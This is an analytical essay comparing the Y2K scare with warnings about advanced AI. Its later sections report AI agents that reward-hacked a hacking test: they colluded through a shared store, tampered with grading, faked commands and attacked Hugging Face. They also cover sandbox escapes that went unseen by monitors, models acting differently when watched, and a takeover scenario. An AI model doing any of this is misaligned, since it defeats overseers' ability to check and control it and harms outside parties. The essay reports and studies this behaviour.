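Quiggin describes the same auditors, lawyers and committees as a source of bias. A manager who recommended waiting would get modest credit for saving money if he was right, but if he was wrong he would take the blame for any failure that anyone could connect to the date. A manager who recommended repairing everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet January would look like proof of good work. Koskinen made nearly the same observation in defence of the spending, telling the US Department of State that after a major failure no manager could have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

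A hypothetical example shows where this bias does damage. Suppose a manager dreads blame for a failure 19 times as much as he values credit for a saving. He will then recommend waiting only if the chance of failure is below 5 per cent. In the earlier example, the repair costs $100,000 whether the firm does it in advance or after a failure.

If the damage would be $2 million, the firm should repair once the chance of failure passes 4.8 per cent, so the frightened manager's advice is almost exactly right. If the damage would be $20,000, the firm should wait unless the chance is above 83 per cent, and his advice is badly wrong. Fear of blame therefore does little harm when the system at risk is a bank's main ledger, but it wastes a lot of money when firms repair door locks and microwave ovens.

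Quiggin thinks the law made the bias worse, above all in the United States. American jurors dislike companies that knowingly ignore a small risk, and this risk was easy for them to understand. He says suits against firms that had not made full repairs were "virtually guaranteed of success", but the judge in the Produce Palace case dismissed part of the suit. Britain and Australia have similar negligence law, and American warnings reached Australian newspapers within days. Companies in countries without that legal tradition had less to fear. His theory explains Australia and Italy well enough, but not Sweden's high spending.

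He attributes the spending to a problem with information rather than to lobbying. In his account, sceptics who spoke up bore all the consequences if they were wrong but shared the benefits with everybody if they were right, so few spoke up. He suggests giving somebody the official job of arguing the other side, as the Catholic Church once did with its "Devil's Advocate" in cases of sainthood, though he doubts that this would have prevented the overspending.

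His account leaves out that the incentives had strongly favored inaction for 25 years. A manager who paid for repairs in 1986 spent his own budget to spare a successor trouble, and nobody blamed the managers who did nothing. Anderson's boss raised the problem and ended up resigning. Even in September 1997, half of the major federal agencies had not finished assessing their systems. Auditors and regulators corrected those incentives for large, slow projects by holding the people in charge at the time responsible for neglect.

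The two views are compatible because they apply to different systems and different years. The pressure was useful for critical business software up to 1998. But it also applied to trivial systems, and there was no mechanism for reducing it as test results improved, because regulators could punish firms only for doing too little.

### Sellers and alarmists

Some of those warning about Y2K also sold help in fixing it. Gartner promoted concern about Y2K and advised companies on what to do about it. The trade association for British computing services and software firms co-sponsored Taskforce 2000. Suppliers could also exploit the auditors' demand for certificates. Thomas says some sold replacements by refusing to certify equipment that had no clock in it.

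Koskinen thought such selling played only a very small part. He said many corporations and agencies used their own staff, though he admitted that statistics on this were hard to pin down. He thought their budgets grew because the work was harder than expected, citing the federal budget, which had started at under $3 billion. Quiggin, who had every reason to blame the consultants, thinks they "merely" amplified and took advantage of a concern that was already well developed. The early history supports Koskinen and Quiggin, because Anderson's boss had nothing to sell and the New York Stock Exchange was working on the problem before there was much of a Y2K industry.

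It is harder to tell whether exaggeration was needed to get attention. Thomas disliked the hype but still lists some of it as "a necessary step" to attract attention and speed up the repairs. Slate likewise attributes de Jager and Moynihan's success to their focus on the worst case. One computer worker went further, claiming in an online discussion that public panic was the only reason executives took any notice. Harihareswara, who says she spent only a few hours on the question, checked that claim against academic studies in *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change* (2019). She concluded that media attention had mattered, but that regulators, auditors, insurers and industry groups had also been crucial. People inside companies also had to believe that neither doomsayers nor computer departments seeking "more turf" were overstating the threat, so wild claims could make a manager's job harder.

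Frightening publicity seems to have done little by itself. Small firms saw the same headlines as everybody else, but most had no bank examiner or stock market regulator asking questions, and many planned to do nothing. This is only rough evidence, because small firms also had less to lose.

Alarm also caused problems. Koskinen said he spent a year and a half struggling to convince people that the repairs were making progress. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, which covers both terrorism and the millennium bug, argues that people who doubt that knowledge can help them manage risks tend to dramatise uncertainty and plan for what is possible instead of what is probable. This fits the worry about embedded chips in 1998, when estimates of the failure rate differed widely and proved unreliable, but not the banks, whose programmers could run their software with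 the date set to 2000 and see the errors.

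## Does Y2K make warnings about AI more or less believable?

Some researchers and public figures warn that advanced AI could escape human control and even wipe out humanity. People who doubt these warnings cite Y2K as a technological alarm that came to nothing, while those who believe them cite it as a real danger that people averted because they heeded the warnings.

### Who cites Y2K, and for what

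The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker uses Y2K to cast doubt on warnings about AI. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he calls annihilation by AI one of several threats that look to him like "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug". He compares the programmers who took credit for the quiet rollover to a salesman who credits his elephant repellent for the absence of elephants, and says that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either.

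Pinker is largely right about small businesses. His claim about countries is weaker, because many of them had used corrections from abroad or made late repairs. He also judges Y2K by its wildest forecasts. He says "tech-savvy authorities" predicted falling planes and missile launches, but his example is a remark in which President Clinton only stresses urgency, and the Senate committee had expected no planes to fall.

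He dismisses the AI danger on the grounds that a designed intelligence need not share the human urge to dominate, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not give it control without testing it. If these arguments are sound, the AI warning is weak, but their soundness does not depend on whether Y2K was a near miss or a false alarm.

Other sceptics make the same kind of argument without mentioning Y2K, so their arguments are not evidence about it. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS calls AI the latest in a series of panics, all of them wrong. His examples include famine, overpopulation and peak oil. *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who forecast mass famine in 1968.

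*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. Its author, who works on software maintenance, gives humanity "a solid F" for its response to Covid-19 and presents Y2K as a success that people should hope to repeat with AI. The post takes its evidence from Thomas's lecture, including the 15 reactor shutdowns that probably never happened. Even without that error, the evidence would show only that people can deal with a danger in time, not that AI is dangerous.

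In her late 2023 column *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Peggy Noonan uses Y2K to explain why people might ignore the danger of AI. Her title implies that Y2K was not real, though she also writes that remedies "may have saved the day". Her main point comes from an acquaintance who called this century "a reverse Y2K". People had braced for computers to cause havoc on one night, and when it passed quietly, few watched for the slower social and political harm that computers did afterwards. Noonan thinks people are accepting AI just as passively. She believes AI is dangerous because of the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and her distrust of the people who run Silicon Valley.

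Loeb wrote in May 2026 that Y2K cannot show whether AI will end the world. He thinks Y2K is more useful for noticing dull risks. Two-digit years spread through standards that saved money, and by the 1990s even people who never used a computer depended on computers for electricity, banking and telephones. Loeb asks which of today's harmless-looking standards will cause trouble in thirty years. Banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry are adopting AI, so people who refuse to use it may still come to depend on it.

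Loeb's argument is the safest of these because it holds whether or not the repairs were worth the money. But dependence alone does not show how much harm a failure would do. American power companies depended on computers, yet the evidence that date faults would have cut off the electricity is weak. Finding out what a faulty AI system could do to a bank likewise requires examining that bank.

### Choosing the reference class

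Judging warnings about AI by Y2K means using a reference class, a group of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. An insurer does this when it sets a young driver's premium from the accident records of other young drivers. This works because there are millions of young drivers and it is clear who counts as one. Warnings about technology are few and varied, and Y2K could belong to at least three reference classes.

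| Group | Other members | What the group suggests about the AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Ehrlich's famines; the American swine flu programme of 1976 | Discount it |
| Averted harms | The ozone hole; acid rain | Act on it, because the harm will come if nobody does |
| Computer failures | The aluminium plant; the Down's syndrome screening software | Expect many local errors that staff soon repair, and a few that nobody notices for some time |

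The Y2K warnings don't all belong in one group. The claims that date faults were common and that many business systems would fail belong with the averted harms, while the forecasts of cascading failures and social collapse belong with the false alarms. The group of computer failures contains only mistakes in ordinary programs, which are not what people worry about when they fear that AI will escape control.

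Writers who are equally sceptical about AI can classify ozone depletion differently. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) lists it among the past scares that should make readers smile at the AI warning, while Pinker counts it among the global challenges that the world has met.

In a short list of past warnings, the share that were sound can depend heavily on how we count the cases where people took precautions and little went wrong. Suppose a list has ten warnings. In three cases serious harm followed, in four nobody did much and nothing happened, and in three people took precautions and little went wrong. If the cases with precautions count as false alarms, three warnings in ten were sound. If they count as averted harms, six in ten were. Leaving them out gives three in seven, or 43 per cent. Any list that includes Y2K has the same problem.

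### Why remembered alarms are a biased sample

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee. The blogger algon33 summarised this kind of argument in October 2025: people once said that television, coffee shops and textile machines would ruin society, but the world has thrived.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that anyone who looks for a mistaken alarm will always find one, so we learn almost nothing from the example. We would learn slightly more from an alarm picked at random. He also listed dangers that people worried about too little, including tobacco and leaded petrol. A sceptic who argues from past panics would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has done so.

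He applies the same standard to his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard discovered how to make one. That mistaken denial does not show that superhuman AI is possible, just as the Y2K near miss does not show that it is dangerous.

Memory biases the sample of past warnings even when nobody picks the examples on purpose. People remember a disaster more than the warning that came before it, and a warning that people act on can look mistaken because their action prevented the harm (the prevention paradox). Even if ninety out of a hundred serious warnings had been right, a writer could still fill an article with the ten that were wrong.

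The scoring can be biased too. Lewis counts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure, because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. The forecast was too high, but a government that had prepared for it would have been much better off than one that had dismissed it. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, includes the fear, common in the 1930s, that bombing would destroy European civilisation. War came, bombers burned cities, and about 7 per cent of Europe's people died. Civilisation did survive, but the people who had warned of a terrible war were hardly raising a false alarm. Landau-Taylor advises readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

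### Counting false alarms properly

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner tried to count false positives instead of relying on anecdotes. They searched the literature on health and the environment, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They called a case a false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist.

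Only four of the 88 cases were found to be false positives: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a blight that did not return. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the share of false positives would rise from about 5 to about 38 per cent.

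The result counts against lists of false alarms, because critics of regulation had supplied many of the cases and most did not hold up. But it does not show how often warnings are wrong. The chapter leaves out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no such link, so the claim was a false alarm in any ordinary sense, and it persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Cambridge Network published this objection to the definition, along with the objection that "high confidence" was the authors' subjective judgement.

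Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are rare compared with neglected dangers. They could not measure this because the agency's earlier volume collected only neglected dangers. A fair comparison would need a sample of all warnings, including those that nobody argued about afterwards.

Y2K would not be a false positive by their definition, because date faults did stop machines. But the definition does not cover whether the response was proportionate, which is what people dispute about Y2K. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged certain sensitive mountain forests, even though most forests showed no known harm.

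The swine flu case shows how a reference class can mislead careful people. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic, so officials had reason to expect another. The government set aside 135 million dollars for vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people. No epidemic came, and the programme caused some deaths.

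The decision still looks defensible given what was known at the time. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States 3.9 billion dollars, so on money alone the programme was worth its price if it cut the chance of a similar pandemic by about 3.5 percentage points. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal, but the committee never properly discussed this.

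### Why survival proves little

Sceptics often add that the world is still here. McKenzie quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asks how many years must pass without the world ending before people admit that their reason for expecting the end was wrong. That is a fair question about a forecast with a date, like Ehrlich's.

A record of predicted disasters that never happened is poor evidence against the risk of human extinction, because every living civilisation has avoided extinction so far, whether it was safe or lucky. Suppose humanity had faced ten dangers, each with an even chance of killing everyone. It would survive all ten in about one world in a thousand, and a columnist in that world could truthfully write that none of the ten disasters had happened.

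A civilisation's survival is some evidence that the dangers it faced were small, since small dangers make survival more likely. Survivors can also count smaller disasters, and if these are rare, the largest ones may be rarer still. But nearly all of human history comes from before anyone could build anything like advanced AI, so it is poor evidence about the danger from AI.

Unlike extinction, the worst disasters forecast for Y2K would have left many people alive to describe them. The quiet January of 2000 is therefore evidence against those forecasts in a way that human survival is not evidence against a warning of extinction.

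### Did Y2K make people stop listening?

Scientific American reported soon after the rollover that survivalist websites were getting record traffic, much of it from disillusioned visitors who wondered how they had been "taken in". Officials answered that the repairs had averted the problem. Five years later, eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* said that planning for the worst case "is usually unwarranted". The Conversation later said people were in danger of drawing "exactly the wrong lessons" from Y2K.

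These impressions cannot show how many people changed their minds. To measure that, researchers would have had to ask the same people before and after the rollover how much they trusted expert warnings, and then account for other events in between.

Noonan's account suggests that people who credit programmers with preventing a Y2K disaster may have become just as complacent as people who think consultants promoted a hoax, because on either view an ordinary person could do nothing and be fine. If Y2K did have this effect, it made later warnings less persuasive but no less likely to be true.

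### What one disputed case can add

Suppose someone remembers ten serious warnings about technology, thinks five were sound, and so gives a new warning a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Adding Y2K to the list lowers the estimate to 5 in 11, or 45 per cent, if it was a false alarm, and raises it to 6 in 11, or 55 per cent, if the danger was real. If the person thinks the two equally likely, the estimate stays at 50 per cent. Settling the dispute over Y2K would therefore move the estimate by only about five points, much less than good evidence about AI itself could.

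Y2K would matter more to the credibility of AI warnings if the same people had made both. Yardeni's forecasts for 2000 are a reason to be wary of his next recession forecast. But Hinton did not forecast Y2K failures to sell repairs. According to Noonan, he began to warn of an "existential threat" from AI soon after he left Google. Lewis suspects companies and commentators of using talk of apocalypse to get attention. His suspicion is a good reason to check who gains from a particular AI warning, but the Y2K consultants' motives cannot show anyone's motives now.

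A single case, such as Y2K, can disprove a claim about all cases. The card terminals that rejected valid cards disprove the claim that technical warnings are always invented, and the forecasts of collapse disprove the claim that experts never exaggerate, but hardly anybody makes either claim.

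## Which features of the Y2K case carry over to advanced AI?

People who believe the warnings about AI might want to copy the way governments and firms dealt with Y2K. How much they can copy depends on the warning, because Y2K resembles some AI dangers much more closely than others.

### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

Among the risks of advanced AI, accidents most resemble Y2K, because banks, hospitals and power companies may come to rely on AI systems that sometimes give wrong answers. Loeb, who is concerned with this kind of dependence, notes that a presidential commission cited Y2K as an example of it in 1997, and that a directive Clinton issued the next year said automated, interlinked systems had created "new vulnerabilities". As with Y2K, the faults that cause such accidents are unintentional, and engineers can find many of them by looking.

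Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose, for example to break into computers or to plan an attack with a germ. Y2K had no attacker, so a date fault stayed repaired, whereas a criminal who meets one safeguard will look for a way round it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still bypass every system in some way.

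Of the warnings about advanced AI, Y2K least resembles loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people cannot stop or correct them.

### No date to work towards

Y2K had a deadline that everybody knew. In the blog post *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) complains that AI risk is "perpetually 'five years away'".

The best evidence on how fast the danger might be approaching is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and it was given access to internal data by Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying performance records, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were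 improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. But the estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

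Doubling the pace of AI development could leave too little time for safety work. If a method for controlling some future system needs three years of work, and the system was five years away at the old pace, then at double the pace the system would arrive in two and a half years, six months before the method is ready. The method would be on time only if AI also sped up the safety work by at least a fifth. Something like this happened with Y2K, when automated tools made late repairs much cheaper, but nobody had planned on it.

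AI companies have tried to use thresholds instead of dates, promising to take stricter precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who have seen the same private data can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas everyone knew when 1 January 2000 would arrive.

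The date also let people check the Y2K forecasts, since by the spring of 2000 it was clear that the recession Yardeni predicted had not come. An undated warning about AI cannot be proved wrong in this way. The missing date matters much less for accidents, which will turn up one at a time as organisations adopt AI, just as most date faults did.

### How the agents got to Hugging Face

Y2K could be explained to a senator as a subtraction error, but loss of control of AI takes longer to explain. Developers train an AI system by rewarding good results, and the system may learn to get the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Until recently the published cases were small, such as a program that edited the tests it had to pass. The largest known case came in July 2026, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,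 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs most of it.

OpenAI, another leading AI company, was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

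OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from one shared store. Agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in the store, and on 8 July one of them began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in less than a week.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without doing it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI apparently had no such check. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer by swapping the target software, altering the records or tampering with the grading. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the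 scorer worked. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had managed to show one command while running another.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The case shows that reward hacking is real and can grow large, much as Chrysler's test showed that a date fault could lock a factory's doors. It is weaker evidence about everyday use because the agents had instructions to hack, and 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into as instructed, according to an estimate quoted in a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in his summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that the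 faked commands were trials anyone could easily spot. In its reasoning, at least one agent called the plan malicious, and it did not take part.

Organisations other than OpenAI have had this problem. AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task in one of its tests, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

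A Y2K programmer could read the code and identify the line that would fail. An AI model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. People can now observe the mechanism behind that behaviour as it operates, but they cannot yet predict it.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Setting a computer's clock forward was a fair test for Y2K faults because a payroll program runs the same way on a false date as on a true one. An AI system, however, may behave differently in a test than in use.

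Developers often use a second AI system to monitor an AI agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

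A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times indicate how difficult the problems are, and they suggest how much reasoning a monitor might never see.

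In another test, researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of all its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of them. The researchers had also switched off its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The test therefore measures what a model can do when told to escape, and gives little evidence of how often it would try unprompted.

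Companies cannot easily stop models from becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning, because this trend seems to come from the same changes that make models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced it to stages of development. Models that predicted text more accurately after their initial training could also reason better without writing anything down. Later training by reward could give them more control over what they wrote. OpenAI's researchers called these imperfect measures, but concluded that models would become harder to monitor in this way as they became more intelligent.

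AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, 凤凰网 reported, which makes passing any test weaker evidence that a model is safe. The numbers in the following example are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having some dangerous tendency, and a test reveals that tendency nine times in ten. After a pass, the chance is about 1 per cent. If the model often recognises the test and behaves well, so that the test reveals the tendency only three times in ten, the chance after a pass is still about 7 per cent. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls better tools for measuring AI safety an urgent need.

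Mills (2026) says in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Good behaviour and well-hidden bad behaviour would then look increasingly alike. This gives the prevention paradox a new form, in which people cannot tell whether a danger is absent or just not visible.

Investigating an incident afterwards is also hard. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 extremely long records, and roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. They had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they said were often unreliable, and they mostly used a model that had played a minor part in the attack. OpenAI could also redact their report. Commenters on LessWrong objected that the investigation was too narrow and not truly independent, though several were glad it had happened.

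Governments want to run their own tests. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. Lawfare, a legal website, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. Such a system has more power than most Y2K committees had. But it depends on the same tests, and The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

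### Repairing something that companies want

Y2K programmers knew four ways to repair a date, and the work was tedious but well understood. Most of their method still applies to accidents with AI. A hospital can list the places where it uses AI, rank them by the harm an error would do, test the important ones against real records and keep a manual procedure ready. It should also look for answers that are wrong but believable, like those the Down's syndrome screening software gave.

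Programmers could fix a Y2K date by adding two digits to the year, but loss of control has no equivalent repair. "Alignment is not solved", AISI wrote, meaning that developers cannot guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Punishing cheating is the obvious repair, but it can make things worse. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that if developers punish visible cheating while still rewarding completed tasks, the model's best strategy is to cheat where nobody can see it.

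Nobody wanted the faults that two-digit years caused, and a bank lost nothing it valued by fixing them. As Bryan puts it, "Y2K was a bug. AI is a feature." For example, OpenAI called the model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face its "highly-persistent internal model". Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a task is hard, but when the task is impossible, the same persistence may lead it to look for another way in. Removing that persistence makes the product worse, so some of the hazard is likely to remain for commercial reasons.

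### Who gives the warning and who pays

By 1998 hardly any experts denied that date faults existed, but they disagreed about how much harm the faults would do. Experts on AI disagree about more basic matters. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict years of progress within months once AI automates AI research, and that significant disagreement remained. METR's later findings from Anthropic have moved some people towards expecting rapid change, but they do not settle whether it would end in loss of control.

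Some of the gravest warnings come from people inside AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares when he left, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting his own investment.

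Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof and nothing a regulator could act on. The complaint is fair, and it marks a difference from Y2K. A manager who doubted a Y2K consultant could run a test, but someone who doubts Coxon has to trust either him or his former employers, whose best evidence is confidential.

In both cases, some of the people giving warnings had a financial interest in them. Bryan observes that Y2K consultants had only a limited time to sell their services, while an AI company can sell both the fear of superintelligence and the superintelligence itself. But warning of catastrophe also invites regulation, which gives an AI company a reason not to do it.

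The incentives for AI developers differ from those in the Y2K case. A bank kept most of the benefit of its own Y2K repairs, but an AI developer that slows down to run more tests bears the burden alone and gives its rivals an advantage, while everybody shares the extra safety. Competition also limits what companies will disclose. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

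### One careless developer

Y2K repairs also protected people who had not paid for them. For loss of control of advanced AI, and for some kinds of misuse, the effects on others may instead be harmful, because one company's carelessness could hurt people who had been careful.

Hugging Face is a small example. It had not launched the agents that attacked it and had no say in how OpenAI isolated them.

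An example with invented numbers shows how much the direction matters. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster if careful and a 10 per cent chance if careless, and a disaster at any one harms everybody.

| Developers | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All ten careful | 10% |
| Nine careful, one careless | 18% |
| All ten careless | 65% |

The one careless developer nearly doubles the risk for everybody, including countries that have no AI companies. The nine careful ones can do little about it, since a 10 per cent risk would remain even if they took perfect care. A shared Y2K correction worked the opposite way, because one company that got it right was enough for all its customers. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between "best-shot" goods, where the best contribution decides the outcome, and "weakest-link" goods, where the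 worst one does.

This undermines the advice to wait, which works when others' efforts protect you and which suited Australia because it could perhaps have left others to repair the equipment it had purchased. It also means a national effort, however thorough, cannot be enough by itself, whereas a bank in 1999 could make most of its own systems safe whatever its competitors did.

The reversal is only partial. Harm from AI accidents is mostly local. For example, an AI system that gives bad advice in one bank mainly harms that bank and its customers. Attackers who want to misuse AI can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, but a defence at the target, such as stronger access controls on a database, still protects whoever installs it.

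Sharing safety methods would still help everyone. A test that reveals cheating, or a better way to isolate agents, is easy to copy and could help careless developers catch up with careful ones. AISI has published parts of its evaluation software and agreed to share findings with its Australian counterpart. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and allow deeper, ideally independent, investigation of the worst ones. That would do for AI what the brochure on date-sensitive equipment did for chemical plants.

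Y2K suggests two cautions about sharing safety tools among AI developers. A reluctant developer may leave a safety method unused, as some system owners did with Y2K upgrades. And if every company relies on the same monitor, they will all miss the problems it misses, much as a Y2K error in one screening program affected nine hospitals.

### The case for repair after failure

The strongest argument that society can handle AI much as it handled earlier technologies comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is trivial. They argue that AI's effects depend on how people adopt it, and that adoption is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and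 the work.

Slow adoption gives people time to notice failures. A company is unlikely to let an AI system control something vital until the system has worked reliably on something less important, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions should fail where the damage is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control does not depend on alignment alone. Engineers can limit what a system can access, add circuit breakers that stop it, and check its work, as they do with other unreliable machines. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences against misuse that are close to the target. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the link.

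They therefore favor a policy of resilience, which means building the ability to absorb and repair harm of any kind. They oppose confining AI to a few trusted companies, partly because that would create single points of failure. Their position is close to Quiggin's "watchfulness", but it involves more preparation.

Much of the Y2K record suggests that people can manage technology failures as they arise. The failures arrived over months, and operators worked around most of them. Some of the evidence from 2026 suggests the same about AI. The monitor in AISI's sandbox test caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes, and METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it.

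In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than the theory allows, and that AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for anyone else. A system capable of deception might also behave well in minor tasks and badly later, so a good record would be weaker evidence than it is for a motor.

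The Hugging Face attack strengthens the part of this reply that concerns the AI companies themselves. OpenAI was running the main model internally and had never released it to customers, so the slow stages of adoption did not apply. The company also missed the attack while it was happening. METR's findings at Anthropic support the same point, since the company was already using AI heavily to develop more AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for hospitals and power grids than for AI laboratories.

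### The case that there is no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since well before 2026 that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He reasons that engineers normally learn from failures, and can do so with an AI system too weak to resist correction. But the systems that matter are strong enough to resist, and the only way to test how such a system behaves when it can overpower people is to let it have that ability. If it then turns out to have the wrong goals, people can no longer repair it.

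On this view, the small AI failures that reassure Narayanan and Kapoor are misleading because they come from systems that had no chance of succeeding. Early Y2K failures were representative of later ones because a date fault in 1999 was the same as one in 2000.

In her August 2026 essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's investigators, describes how people might lose control of AI. In her scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They then weaken the security and monitoring systems that might detect it, and recruit newer and more capable models as the company trains them. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to these models until they effectively run it. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on them too. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to take the first step within about six months.

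Cotra felt that the attack was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacking of half a year earlier. This was an impression, not a measurement, but what she saw had changed her mind. She had expected a few stray agents to steal answers, but found 1,200 agents and long projects to undermine the scoring. She also noted that the agents had hardly tried to hide from people. Later ones might, so she doubted the world would get another warning this clear.

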